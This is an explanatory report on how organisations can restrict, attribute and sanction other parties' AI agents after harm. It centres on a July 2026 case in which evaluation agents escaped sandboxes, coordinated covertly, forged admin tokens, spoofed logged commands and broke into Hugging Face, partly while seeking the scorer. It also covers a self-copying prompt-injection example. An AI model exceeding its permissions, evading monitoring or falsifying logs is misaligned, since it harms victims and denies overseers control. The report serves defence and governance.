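# Restricting Interactions with Another Developer's AI Agents after a Harmful Deployment

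## What it means to restrict another party's agents

Restricting another party's AI agents means limiting or ending the dealings that one's own systems have with them. When one organisation's agent harms others, a company that trades with it, a platform it operates on, or a developer whose own agents exchange messages with it must decide whether to keep dealing with it, on what terms and for how long. Restrictions range from a cap on the number of requests the agent may send to a complete refusal of contact. There is no single accepted procedure for this decision, and the relevant proposals are scattered across work on agent identity, multi-agent governance, internet security and platform law.

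*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines an AI agent as software built on a large language model that works out its own steps towards a goal set by people and then carries them out. The Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* contrasts agents with chatbots, which answer and then wait for the user. An agent runs in a loop. It makes a plan, acts through whatever tools it has (a browser, a payment account, a database), takes in the result and continues from there. This matters for restrictions because a refusal is also a result, and an agent whose request fails on one route may try another before anyone notices the first failure.

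### How agents of different organisations meet

*When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) describes how organisations already use agents to book appointments, check stock and draft emails. While doing these tasks, the agents interact with those of partners, suppliers and customers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian department, gives the fullest account of these interactions. It uses "link" to mean any channel through which one agent affects another.

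The simplest link is a message in ordinary language. Another is a call to a service, in which an agent sends a structured request to a program that another company runs. A third is a purchase. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some bank customers authorise an agent to complete a purchase, and lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent made it. Agents can also affect one another without direct contact, through a public directory of tools. If two companies' agents use the same price-comparison tool from such a directory, anyone who tampers with the tool can affect both. Agents are also increasingly adding tools to these directories. According to work from the UK's AI Security Institute cited by Reid and colleagues, the share of tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later among those that follow the Model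 Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software.

Deliberate connections between companies' agents remain uncommon, though. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that most kept their agents on internal work or gave outward-facing ones very narrow tasks. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. Accidental meetings are harder to rule out. A company may build a service portal for human customers, some of whom send a personal agent instead, such as one built on the open-source framework OpenClaw. The company cannot force them to disclose this.

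### Who stands behind an agent

Suppose a parts supplier runs a purchasing agent that exchanges prices and orders with the agent of a manufacturer that buys its parts. The supplier licenses its agent from a software company, which built it on an AI laboratory's language model. The software company and the laboratory are both *developers*, organisations that build the agent or the model inside it. The supplier is the *operator*, the organisation or person that runs the agent and is responsible for its conduct. The *user* is whoever the agent acts for, which here is also the supplier. If a broker ran the agent for a dozen suppliers, the broker would be the operator and the suppliers would be the users. To the manufacturer, the supplier's agent is a *counterparty agent*, one that another party runs and that one's own agents or services deal with.

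One organisation can hold several of these roles. In July 2026, OpenAI was both developer and operator of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. In the supplier's case, different organisations hold the roles, so a complaint can go to the wrong one.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents are not legal entities, so the agent itself cannot legally receive the complaint. They propose linking each agent or its actions to a person or company, much as a licence plate and a registry link a car to its driver. They also distinguish the underlying model from an agent *instance*, which is one running copy with its own history, memory and tools, working for a particular user. Two instances of the same product can behave differently and may deserve different treatment, so misconduct by the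 supplier's agent does not prove that the software company's other customers have harmful agents. But Reid and colleagues warn that a flaw in a shared design can recur identically across a whole population of agents. Whether to restrict one agent or all agents of its kind therefore depends on where the fault lies, which the manufacturer will rarely know on the first day.

### What a party can do to an agent it does not run

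Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. The power to act against a misbehaving agent shrinks from one setting to the next.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent in the system. It sets their permissions and controls the network they work on, so it can stop an agent, withdraw its tools or return the system to an earlier state. But if an agent has launched sub-agents and the shutdown signal does not reach them, they keep running after the agent stops. An organisation can also wrongly assume that it governs every agent. Once a customer or supplier uses its own agent to deal with the organisation, part of the system is outside the organisation's authority.

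Under *federated governance*, several organisations place agents in a shared environment and accept common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or a marketplace sets for them. Contractual rules cover conduct, liability and disputes, while technical rules cover message formats, identity checks and monitoring. A member still cannot inspect or halt another member's agent, but the shared framework can act on everything that passes between the agents. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a marketplace whose monitoring detects sellers' pricing agents raising prices in parallel, and an automatic circuit breaker then suspends those agents from trading. Members can also agree in advance on cancellation periods and arbitrators. Without such terms, a party whose agent has closed a deal or handed over data cannot reverse that action on its own.

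In *open environments*, no common authority exists, and parties adopt shared standards only if they wish to. A company there controls only its own agents and systems. It can treat every counterparty as untrusted, and it can set a policy on which outside agents its own may deal with, for what stakes, after what checks, and what conduct will end the dealings. It cannot compel another party's agent to identify itself, and Reid and colleagues conclude that no party has the standing to enforce a shutdown across such an environment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that interactions of this kind create risks that no single organisation can fully see, control or manage.

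A counterparty can refuse to deal with an agent but cannot switch it off. The AI Village, a public experiment run by a project of the non-profit Sage, lets agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file under the list's name, and four agents then spent four days searching for the contents while humans repeatedly told them that the list did not exist. The Village eventually banned o3, after months of similar fabrications. Reid and colleagues call the ban a genuine remedy, but one that came after the damage and applied only on the Village's own platform. The case involved error rather than malice, and the Village had unusually full control over its environment, so a company facing a hostile agent on the open internet should expect a ban to achieve less.

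### Restriction, shutdown and official order

Suppose the supplier's agent goes wrong, and its price list now contains a passage instructing any agent that reads it to forward rival suppliers' quotes to an outside address and to repeat the passage to every other agent it deals with. Security researchers call this kind of self-copying attack *prompt infection*. It works because language models tend to treat text they receive as legitimate instructions. Four different acts could follow, and the manufacturer controls only one of them.

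| Act | Who can perform it | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The manufacturer, or a platform that both firms use | The agent's dealings with the manufacturer, or on that platform | The agent itself and its dealings with everyone else |
| Shutdown | The supplier, as operator | The running agent, and its sub-agents if the signal reaches them | Copies of the same product that other operators run |
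| Recall | The software company or the AI laboratory | Every copy that depends on a service the developer hosts | Copies that operators run independently on their own machines |
| Official order | A regulator or a court | Whatever the order covers, once its addressee complies | Agents of parties beyond the authority's jurisdiction |

The main advantage of a restriction over shutdown, recall or an official order is that it needs nobody's consent and can take effect at once. Shutdown and recall depend on someone else being willing and technically able to carry them out. An official order can force compliance, but it must be addressed to a person or company because an agent is not a legal entity, and it takes as long as the legal process requires. These measures can also complement one another. If the supplier reports that it has shut its agent down, the manufacturer still has reason to keep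 its own restriction in place until it knows that no sub-agent is still running.

Within the first row of the table, the manufacturer has three options. It can *quarantine* the supplier's messages, isolating them for a limited time, such as a day, while it examines them. It can impose a *suspension*, stopping all ordinary dealings and telling the supplier what must change before orders resume. It can also choose *severance*, ending dealings with no planned date or conditions for resuming them. Each of these is a *local block* if it takes effect only on the manufacturer's own systems. *Revocation* affects other parties too. If the supplier's agent carries a *credential*, a digitally signed statement of who runs it or what it may do, the issuer can cancel that credential for everyone who checks it. To choose well, the manufacturer needs *attribution*, meaning knowledge of which agent acted,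 who ran it and who built it. Later it must watch for *re-entry*, the return of the restricted agent or operator under a new identity or through an intermediary, and decide on *readmission*, an authorised return after the supplier has met the conditions.

### What a restriction is for

The most immediate purpose is to contain harm. Chan and colleagues argue that restricting an agent's interactions also limits the damage it can do. If the manufacturer refuses the supplier's messages, the malicious passage can no longer arrive directly from the supplier, but it can still arrive through others. For example, a haulage company's agent might read the same price list and then pass the malicious text to the manufacturer inside a routine delivery notice. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem with shared tools, where a company that has vetted its own agents thoroughly can still be compromised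 through infrastructure it does not own. To contain the harm, the manufacturer therefore needs to know which outside agents and tools its own agents are connected to.

A restriction can also give people time to investigate. Agents act faster than people can review their actions, and each company's logs cover only its own systems, so the manufacturer cannot reconstruct alone what happened inside the supplier's. The supplier may have intended the attack, someone may have compromised its agent without its knowledge, or the agent may have copied the passage from a web page. These possibilities call for very different responses, and a short hold on messages lets the manufacturer investigate before choosing one, though it delays some orders. Investigation can conflict with containment, because isolation lets messages keep arriving as evidence, while a full refusal would turn them away.

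The remaining purpose is deterrence, which means giving someone a reason not to let the harm happen again. Containment can work without the other side knowing about it, but deterrence requires that someone there learns of the restriction, understands the reason for it and has something to lose.

### Why the penalty must reach people

Legal penalties and informal sanctions are unlikely to deter an AI agent itself. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines how law and economics keep human agents, such as employees, brokers and company directors, faithful to those they act for. When a human agent misbehaves, the response can be to end the relationship, impose legal penalties such as fines or the loss of a licence, or apply informal sanctions such as damage to reputation. Penalties and sanctions deter people because people value money, freedom and standing, but AI agents do not value these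 by default. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write of robots that "they will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize", so a fine won't change a robot's behaviour unless its programming already takes account of the fine.

Kolt adds that penalties often address the wrong fault. A penalty can outweigh a disloyal employee's bad motive, but an AI agent frequently causes harm because it cannot do the task properly, for instance when a situation differs from anything in its training data, and a penalty does not make it more competent. Similarly, if an outsider planted the passage, the supplier's agent has no motive for a sanction to correct.

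Kolt thinks giving agents the self-interest they lack would probably backfire. An agent that valued its own funds would have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, which is the problem agency law exists to solve, and an agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

The argument rests on legal and economic reasoning rather than on trials in which agents faced sanctions, and Kolt qualifies it with "by default", noting research in which AI systems showed tendencies to seek power. It also concerns people who govern their own agents. Applying it to someone else's agent is an inference, though a fairly safe one, since a counterparty has even less influence over what the agent pursues. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that dismissal and liability do not deter agents as they deter staff, but their reason is that agents' identities are transient.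 They still list reputation systems, which show an agent's past conduct to those about to deal with it, among the useful controls. Such a system can protect counterparties by warning them, even if the record has no effect on the agent.

Deterrence therefore has to reach the operator or the developer. The supplier loses orders while its agent is suspended, and the software company may lose customers if others hear why. Kolt cites an argument by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that the producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to their reputations. Which firm to press depends on which could have prevented the harm. If the passage got in through a flaw in the software, suspending the supplier puts the direct loss on another victim, although it also gives the supplier a reason to demand a repair. To press either firm, the manufacturer has to know who runs the agent and who built it. Containment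 works without that knowledge, because a refused message does no harm to the agent that would have read it, whoever sent it and for whatever reason.

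## Establishing whose agents caused the harm

Hugging Face cut off the agents that had broken into its systems on July 13, 2026, and learned a week later that they belonged to OpenAI. During that week it could close the routes the agents had used and replace the credentials they had stolen, but it did not know which operator to suspend or ask for an explanation. Unlike containment, action against a particular party requires knowing which agent acted, who ran it and where the fault lies. The right target for a restriction depends on whether the fault lies in one running instance, the way one operator set up its agents, a version of the model or the operator's general practices.

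### The intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a vulnerable program and must submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent broke in. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without the safety filters that OpenAI applies to its public products. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

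Agents that were stuck on such tasks began to exploit Artifactory instead. On July 8 they reached the public internet through it and started leaving one another messages in its folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They count roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

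The agents attacked from other addresses as well as OpenAI's own. On July 9 they took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet, and they used it as a base. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early on July 11 an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers return their own secrets when they processed it. By 16:07 UTC that day an agent was running commands on one of those servers. According to OpenAI, the agents went from a single server process to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

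Hugging Face's automated monitoring flagged the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but names neither a model nor an operator. Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or was running a freely downloadable model. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by the time it published the disclosure. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13.

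OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in Hugging Face's announcement. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal Artifactory service. Responders began stopping the test runs that evening but had not yet connected them to Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files from a storage account that the agents had used at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI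 realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

### What Hugging Face could restrict on each date

The third column below combines steps that Hugging Face reported taking with others that the evidence would have supported.

| Date | What Hugging Face had to go on | Measures open to it |
|---|---|---|
| July 10 | 14 working user credentials in a public dataset on its own platform | Cancelling the credentials, whoever might want them |
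| July 11–13 | An intrusion by an unknown party | Closing the flawed processing routes, replacing stolen credentials, rebuilding servers |
| July 16 | An AI agent system, with model and operator unknown | Blocks on the accounts and outside machines that the agents had used |
| July 17 | An enquiry from OpenAI as a customer | Questions to OpenAI, if OpenAI's network name had already turned up |
| July 20 | Three matching traces and OpenAI's own account | A suspension of OpenAI, with conditions |
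| August 26 | Published findings on causes | Longer measures, or measures against a model or developer |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. It closed the two routes through which the malicious datasets had run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. These steps would have worked just as well against a criminal gang. Cancelling the 14 exposed credentials on July 10 would not have required a suspect either, though the dataset that mattered is easy to pick out in hindsight.

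By contrast, suspending OpenAI on July 20 would have done little to contain the harm. The agents had entered through other people's accounts, so closing OpenAI's customer account would not have blocked them, and OpenAI was already stopping the tests. A suspension could still have put pressure on OpenAI to explain itself and repair its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly asked for some of this. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, reports that he called for complete records of the agent for independent researchers to examine, and for $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence.

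The July 17 enquiry may have been a missed opportunity. OpenAI's report gives no date for Hugging Face's discovery of the Artifactory network name. If Hugging Face had the name by July 17, asking about it could have alerted OpenAI two days before OpenAI's own monitoring did. During those two days, agents were still working their way into OpenAI's research systems, where they gained administrator access to a cluster on July 19.

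### The May activity and the delay in notice

OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face accounts without permission before July. OpenAI records that on May 13 an agent looking for a protein data file searched Hugging Face with a user's exposed access token. On May 26 other agents found six exposed tokens, used them to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face's application-hosting service that let them reach other websites.

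*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, describes evidence of more aggressive conduct. In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the agents had hijacked two user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers from May 13, apparently to look for a way in. Neither he nor OpenAI found evidence linking this to the July attack, and nothing indicated that the probing had succeeded. Two outside experts, from the security company SentinelOne and the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, agreed that the agents were OpenAI's. SentinelOne's researcher relied on how closely the conduct matched the agents' known behaviour. An imitator could copy that behaviour, but OpenAI's record of an agent using a Hugging Face token on the same day makes the attribution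 much stronger. However, the accounts do not fully agree, because OpenAI dates the earliest confirmed file that its agents wrote to an outside platform to May 26, thirteen days after the first of the files that Wiedermann-Moeller describes.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the May 13 token use on August 26, fifteen weeks later. It privately notified Hugging Face about the probing only after Wiedermann-Moeller had flagged it. For some of that time OpenAI probably did not know what its agents had done, but parts of the company had seen related warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) records that an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 responders traced a scan of the internal network to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that someone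 or something had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They rebuilt the service, testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not understand the significance of the message board.

A victim therefore cannot assume that the developer will know its agents caused the harm, or that staff who know will tell anyone outside the company. In another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees learned of their agents' role only after the Nightingale Collective found it. A company that waits for the developer to come forward may wait for months, which is one reason to compare evidence with other firms.

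### Matching the restriction to the fault

After identifying the operator, a victim still has to decide which of that operator's agents to restrict, and whether to restrict other people's agents too. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model surrounded by two layers of software. The *harness* turns the model's output into actions and may require human approval for some of them. The *scaffold* connects the model to tools and memory. A *deployment* is the combination of model, software, tools and permissions that an operator chooses, and the same model can behave very differently in two deployments.

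| Where the fault lies | Evidence that would point there | Proper target |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | Other instances with the same settings behave normally | That instance's session or credential |
| One deployment | The same model behaves normally under other settings | All agents in that deployment |
| A model version | The fault recurs under different operators and settings | Agents that use the version, whoever runs them |
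| The operator's practices | Different models go wrong under the same operator | All of the operator's agents |
| The developer's practices | Faults recur across versions, or the developer ignores or conceals them | The developer's agents and products generally |

Some 700 agents running on two models took part in the July attack, so it did not come from one faulty instance. An internal research model did most of the damage, while agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells, repeated one of the break-ins and copied some private data. OpenAI's evidence suggests that a platform in Hugging Face's position should not have responded by blocking every customer's GPT-5.6 agents. In a test devised after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions used in its public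 products. That would place much of the fault in the test deployment, and a general block would have affected many customers whose agents ran under much safer conditions. But the experiments were preliminary, OpenAI had an interest in the result, and Wijk and colleagues did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

Training also contributed. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed off-limits systems during one of the training runs behind the research model, because they earned rewards when they succeeded this way. This is a fault in the model itself, but OpenAI did not release the model, so a restriction on OpenAI's research systems would have covered it. On July 19 a third model, also internal, used key material left by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to Artifactory. Repeated trouble with different models in one environment suggests that OpenAI's practices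 were also at fault.

Sometimes one contractor's mistake leads to harm by several developers' agents. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) covers several break-ins by models being tested at about the same time. Meta blamed one on Irregular, a contractor that had wrongly given the model internet access, and Anthropic traced three break-ins by its own models to the same misconfiguration. Restricting Irregular's test systems until it fixed the problem would have covered both developers' models, while blocking only Anthropic's would have left Meta's free to break in from the same setup.

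Victims can rarely establish the cause from their own logs. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but their reasoning showed that they mistakenly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hugging Face's losses were the same either way, but the remedies differ, because better protection of the answers would not stop an agent that already has them. METR wants investigations to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and whether training caused the behaviour. It estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A victim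 will therefore usually have to start by restricting the deployment it can identify, then narrow or widen the restriction as it learns more.

### Evidence that points to innocent parties

Nearly every identity that the agents used in July belonged to someone else. They acted through the accounts of Hugging Face users whose credentials had leaked, stored files in an Organization 1 user's account, and launched attacks from an application run by a Modal customer. At one point they used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material. If Hugging Face had assumed that the names in its logs were the attackers' names, it would have punished other victims.

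Modal was especially vulnerable to this mistake. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face amended its account to make clear that the agents had not compromised Modal's infrastructure. They had entered through one customer's unsecured application. Briefly blocking that application would have been a reasonable way to contain the attack, but suspending Modal would have cut off all its other customers over one customer's security lapse.

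Attackers can also deliberately use another company's name. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes a repository that falsely carried OpenAI's name and attracted users who trusted it. An attacker could use the same trick to get an innocent company restricted. For example, a competitor's agent could claim to belong to that company. An attacker can easily plant a network name in a message or a file, so the Artifactory name alone would have been weak evidence against OpenAI. The matching credentials were much harder to fake, because OpenAI had found them in its own investigation and Hugging Face had independently replaced two of them.

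A wrong accusation can do damage well beyond the two companies. Schneier argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Between July 16 and July 20, the public did not know whose agents were responsible, and a confident but wrong claim that they belonged to a foreign developer could have caused such a crisis.

### Records that cross company boundaries

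Hugging Face could trace the attack back only as far as the application hosted on Modal. It learned what had happened there from some of the agents' logs, which it retrieved from that machine while fighting off the intrusion. OpenAI had the records of what happened before that. Staff at the two companies connected the two parts of the attack by comparing credentials, in a conversation that happened largely by luck.

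Better records could make the connection routine. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a supplier's agent sends a price list to a haulier's agent, which passes harmful text from the list to a manufacturer. With a *shared identity*, the original message carries an identifier for the supplier and the particular agent instance, and the haulier's agent keeps it attached when passing the text on. With *signed log segments*, each company digitally signs a record of its own part of the exchange, so it cannot later deny having produced that record. The manufacturer can then ask each company for the entries that bear the identifier and trace the text back to its source.

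A signature does not prevent a company from rewriting its own log and signing the new version. A *tamper-evident log* makes such a change detectable. The company computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, for every entry, using both the entry and the fingerprint before it:

*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)*

Here *eₙ* is the new entry, *hₙ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint and *H* is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the company regularly deposits its latest fingerprint with an outsider, changing an entry made before a deposit creates a mismatch with the deposited fingerprint.

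All of this comes from ordinary computer security, and the July incident shows several ways it could fail with agents. An identifier is lost when a message passes through a service that does not preserve it. In July the agents relayed requests through a public web-testing service and a website that takes screenshots of other pages. Even inside OpenAI, many workloads shared a single Artifactory credential, so it could not show which agent had acted. Signatures are also useless if agents can get the signing key. On July 13 agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign access tokens and forged administrator tokens with it, which Artifactory accepted.

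A log can also be false from the start. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had developed a way to run one command while appearing to run another, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained such spoofing, all of it small in scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. Whatever explains the difference, an agent should not be able to write to the system that records its actions.

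Separate logs can be hard to match even when nobody has altered them. According to Dubach, Hugging Face dates the first recovered root-level command (one with full control of the machine) on an outside sandbox to 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI puts the first confirmed root access in the Modal-hosted application at 11:34. The two times may refer to different events, or some records may be missing. A common identifier for each action would help settle which.

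Finally, the victim needs access to the records. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but it could remove non-public information from their published report and limited them to thirty verbatim extracts of model reasoning. Hugging Face had to ask for records after the event. Companies that expect their agents to interact regularly could agree beforehand on what each will log, how long it will keep the logs and who may inspect them after an incident. An unknown agent on the open internet won't be covered by such an agreement, and its lack of a verifiable identity is itself a reason to give it less access.

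### How much proof each measure needs

A restriction on the wrong party harms someone who did nothing, and the harm grows with the severity and length of the measure. Ordinary expected-cost reasoning gives a rough way to set the standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected party is responsible, *H* the harm that the measure would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost to everyone if it is not. The measure is worth taking when *pH* is greater than *(1 − p)C*, or equivalently when:

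*p > C / (C + H)*

Suppose that holding a supplier's messages for a day would cost $1,000 if the supplier is innocent and prevent $19,000 of harm if it is not. The hold is then justified if the probability that the supplier is responsible is above 5%. A six-month suspension might cost an innocent supplier $300,000. By then the manufacturer has closed the route that the agent used, so the suspension would prevent only a further $100,000 of harm, and the threshold rises to 75%. Lighter measures raise the standard of evidence for heavier ones because they leave less harm to prevent. Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely in the middle of an incident, and a company may be tempted to leave out the supplier's losses, but the comparison supports requiring stronger evidence for each more severe measure.

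| Measure | Evidence needed before imposing it | When it should end |
|---|---|---|
| Block on a message, file or stolen credential | Harmful conduct, whoever is behind it | When the danger has passed |
| Quarantine of an account or deployment | A record linking the conduct to it | After a few days, unless new evidence appears |
| Suspension of an operator | Two independent records that agree, one of which the attacker could not easily plant, and a chance for the operator to answer | On a review date, or when the operator has met the conditions |
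| Block on a model version | The same fault under several operators, or a test that reproduces it in ordinary use | When a corrected version passes the test |
| Severance | Findings on the cause, together with repeated, deliberate or concealed harm | No planned date |

On this standard, Hugging Face had enough evidence to block the intruders from the moment it detected them. It had enough to suspend OpenAI on July 20, when the credentials matched and OpenAI acknowledged the connection. It did not have enough to block all GPT-5.6 agents. The findings of August 26 created an arguable case for severing ties, since OpenAI had missed repeated warnings. But OpenAI had shut down the research model and published a detailed account. Delangue had also said on July 21 that he saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026).

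Harm continues while a company waits for proof. In July the agents spread from one process to several clusters in less than 13 hours, but OpenAI was identified only nine days after their first command on Hugging Face's servers. The standard would have been useless if Hugging Face had needed to identify the developer before acting, but the company contained the agents with the measures in the first row of the table, which did not require knowing whose agents they were.

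The objection is stronger when an attacker can replace whatever the victim blocks. Agents with 14 stolen accounts and the means to harvest more credentials can outpace a victim that closes accounts one at a time. The victim may then have to suspend a whole function, such as the processing of newly uploaded datasets. That step also requires no attribution, but every legitimate user loses the function too.

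Waiting also leaves other potential victims unprotected, and the operator may not know what its agents are doing. A company should therefore share a lead well before it has enough evidence to impose a suspension. For example, a network name in a log is enough to justify telephoning the network's owner, but not suspending it. A hostile owner may respond to the call by destroying evidence, so before calling, the victim should preserve its own records and ask any intermediary, such as a cloud host, to do the same.

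## Choosing how far to restrict

Suppose the manufacturer has good evidence that the supplier's agent sent the infected price list. That evidence may justify a suspension, but a milder measure could prevent almost as much harm while letting most orders continue. The choice depends on which harms each measure would prevent, which would remain possible, and how much the measure would burden both firms.

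### The range of measures

The table lists the measures from mildest to most severe. The ranking is approximate, because a cap of $10 per order could disrupt trade more than a one-day quarantine.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the operator | Nothing directly | All dealings, until the operator acts | Staff time, and a warning to a hostile operator | A minor first fault and an operator who answers |
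| Closer logging | Nothing directly | All dealings, though harm comes to light sooner | Storage, review time and some loss of privacy | Thin or conflicting evidence |
| Rate limit | Floods of messages or orders | A single harmful message | Delays at busy times | Harm that grows with volume |
| Cap on transaction value | Large single losses | Many small losses, and theft of data | Large orders need another route | Harm that consists of lost money |
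| Narrower permissions | Whole kinds of action | Misuse of the remaining permissions | Lost functions | A fault in one function |
| Human approval | Harm that a reviewer can recognise | Hidden or subtle harm | Wages and speed | A few important actions |
| Quarantine | Harm from messages on hold | Other routes, and harm already under way | Delayed orders | Serious suspicion with an unclear cause |
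| Suspension | All ordinary dealings | Indirect routes | Lost trade for both firms | A known operator and a fault it can repair |
| Severance | All dealings, indefinitely | Indirect routes, and return under another name | The relationship, and influence over repairs | Repeated, deliberate or concealed harm |

A notice works only if it reaches someone who can act on it. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) explains that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent warned in one session may not know about the warning in the next. The manufacturer should therefore write to the supplier's staff, and to the software company if the fault seems to lie in its product. Closer logging does not stop harm either, and it is useful only if someone reads the logs, but the manufacturer can start it on very little evidence because it barely affects an innocent supplier.

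Rate limits and value caps reduce the size of a loss. If the manufacturer accepts only ten messages an hour from the supplier, a malfunctioning agent cannot flood it with thousands of false orders, but one infected price list can still get in. With a cap of $5,000 an order, an agent could still spend $100,000 in a day by placing twenty orders, so the manufacturer also needs a limit on the daily total. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies set similar limits on their own agents, covering the rate of actions, total resource use and the frequency of tool calls. They acknowledge that the right thresholds are hard to find. Where agents share a resource, they also recommend keeping the thresholds secret so that agents cannot exploit them.

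Narrower permissions can remove the function that went wrong. The malicious passage got in because the price list contained free text. The manufacturer could instead accept prices only in a fixed form, with fields for the part number, price and delivery date. This would leave no room for an instruction if the software checks each field's contents. The two agents could no longer negotiate in ordinary language, but routine orders would continue. For this incident, a fixed form is probably the best of the milder measures.

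Human approval suits a small number of important actions. Reid and colleagues advise companies to define these in advance, such as purchases above a certain value, but acknowledge that the checks make a system slower and harder to expand. When requests arrive faster than people can examine them, reviewers start to approve them without reading. Reviewers can also miss harm that their screens do not show. Someone who approves an order sees its price and quantity, but probably not an instruction buried in the price list. A clearance period takes less work. The deal takes effect only after a fixed delay, during which a person can cancel it, but this helps only if someone looks at the deal in that time.

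One form of quarantine, described by Reid and colleagues, uses a separate agent with no power to act. It reads untrusted text and passes on a paraphrase, so a hidden instruction cannot trigger a payment directly. Another, which Johnson proposes for a shared knowledge base, is a temporary hold. Any agent can report material that is plainly illegal or immediately dangerous, and a designated reviewer hides it if the report seems credible. After a full review, the material is either restored or kept hidden, and a reporter whose complaint proves unfounded loses reputation. Without this penalty, a quick hold on weak evidence would be an easy way to harass a competitor.

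Suspension and severance have the same immediate effect on the manufacturer's systems, but suspension lets the supplier win back the manufacturer's orders by repairing its agent. Severance removes that incentive, so it makes sense mainly when the supplier has shown that it cannot or will not fix the fault, or when it has hidden earlier harm.

### Graduated sanctions

The idea that penalties should start low and rise comes from research on shared resources. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities managed resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. One feature she found in arrangements that lasted was graduated sanctions, with small penalties for first violations and larger ones for serious or repeated violations.

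Agents that share a resource seem to need such rules too. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language-model agents shared a renewable resource such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the agents usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have used it sustainably. Voluntary restraint does not solve the problem, because a company that tells its agents to hold back loses out to companies that do not.

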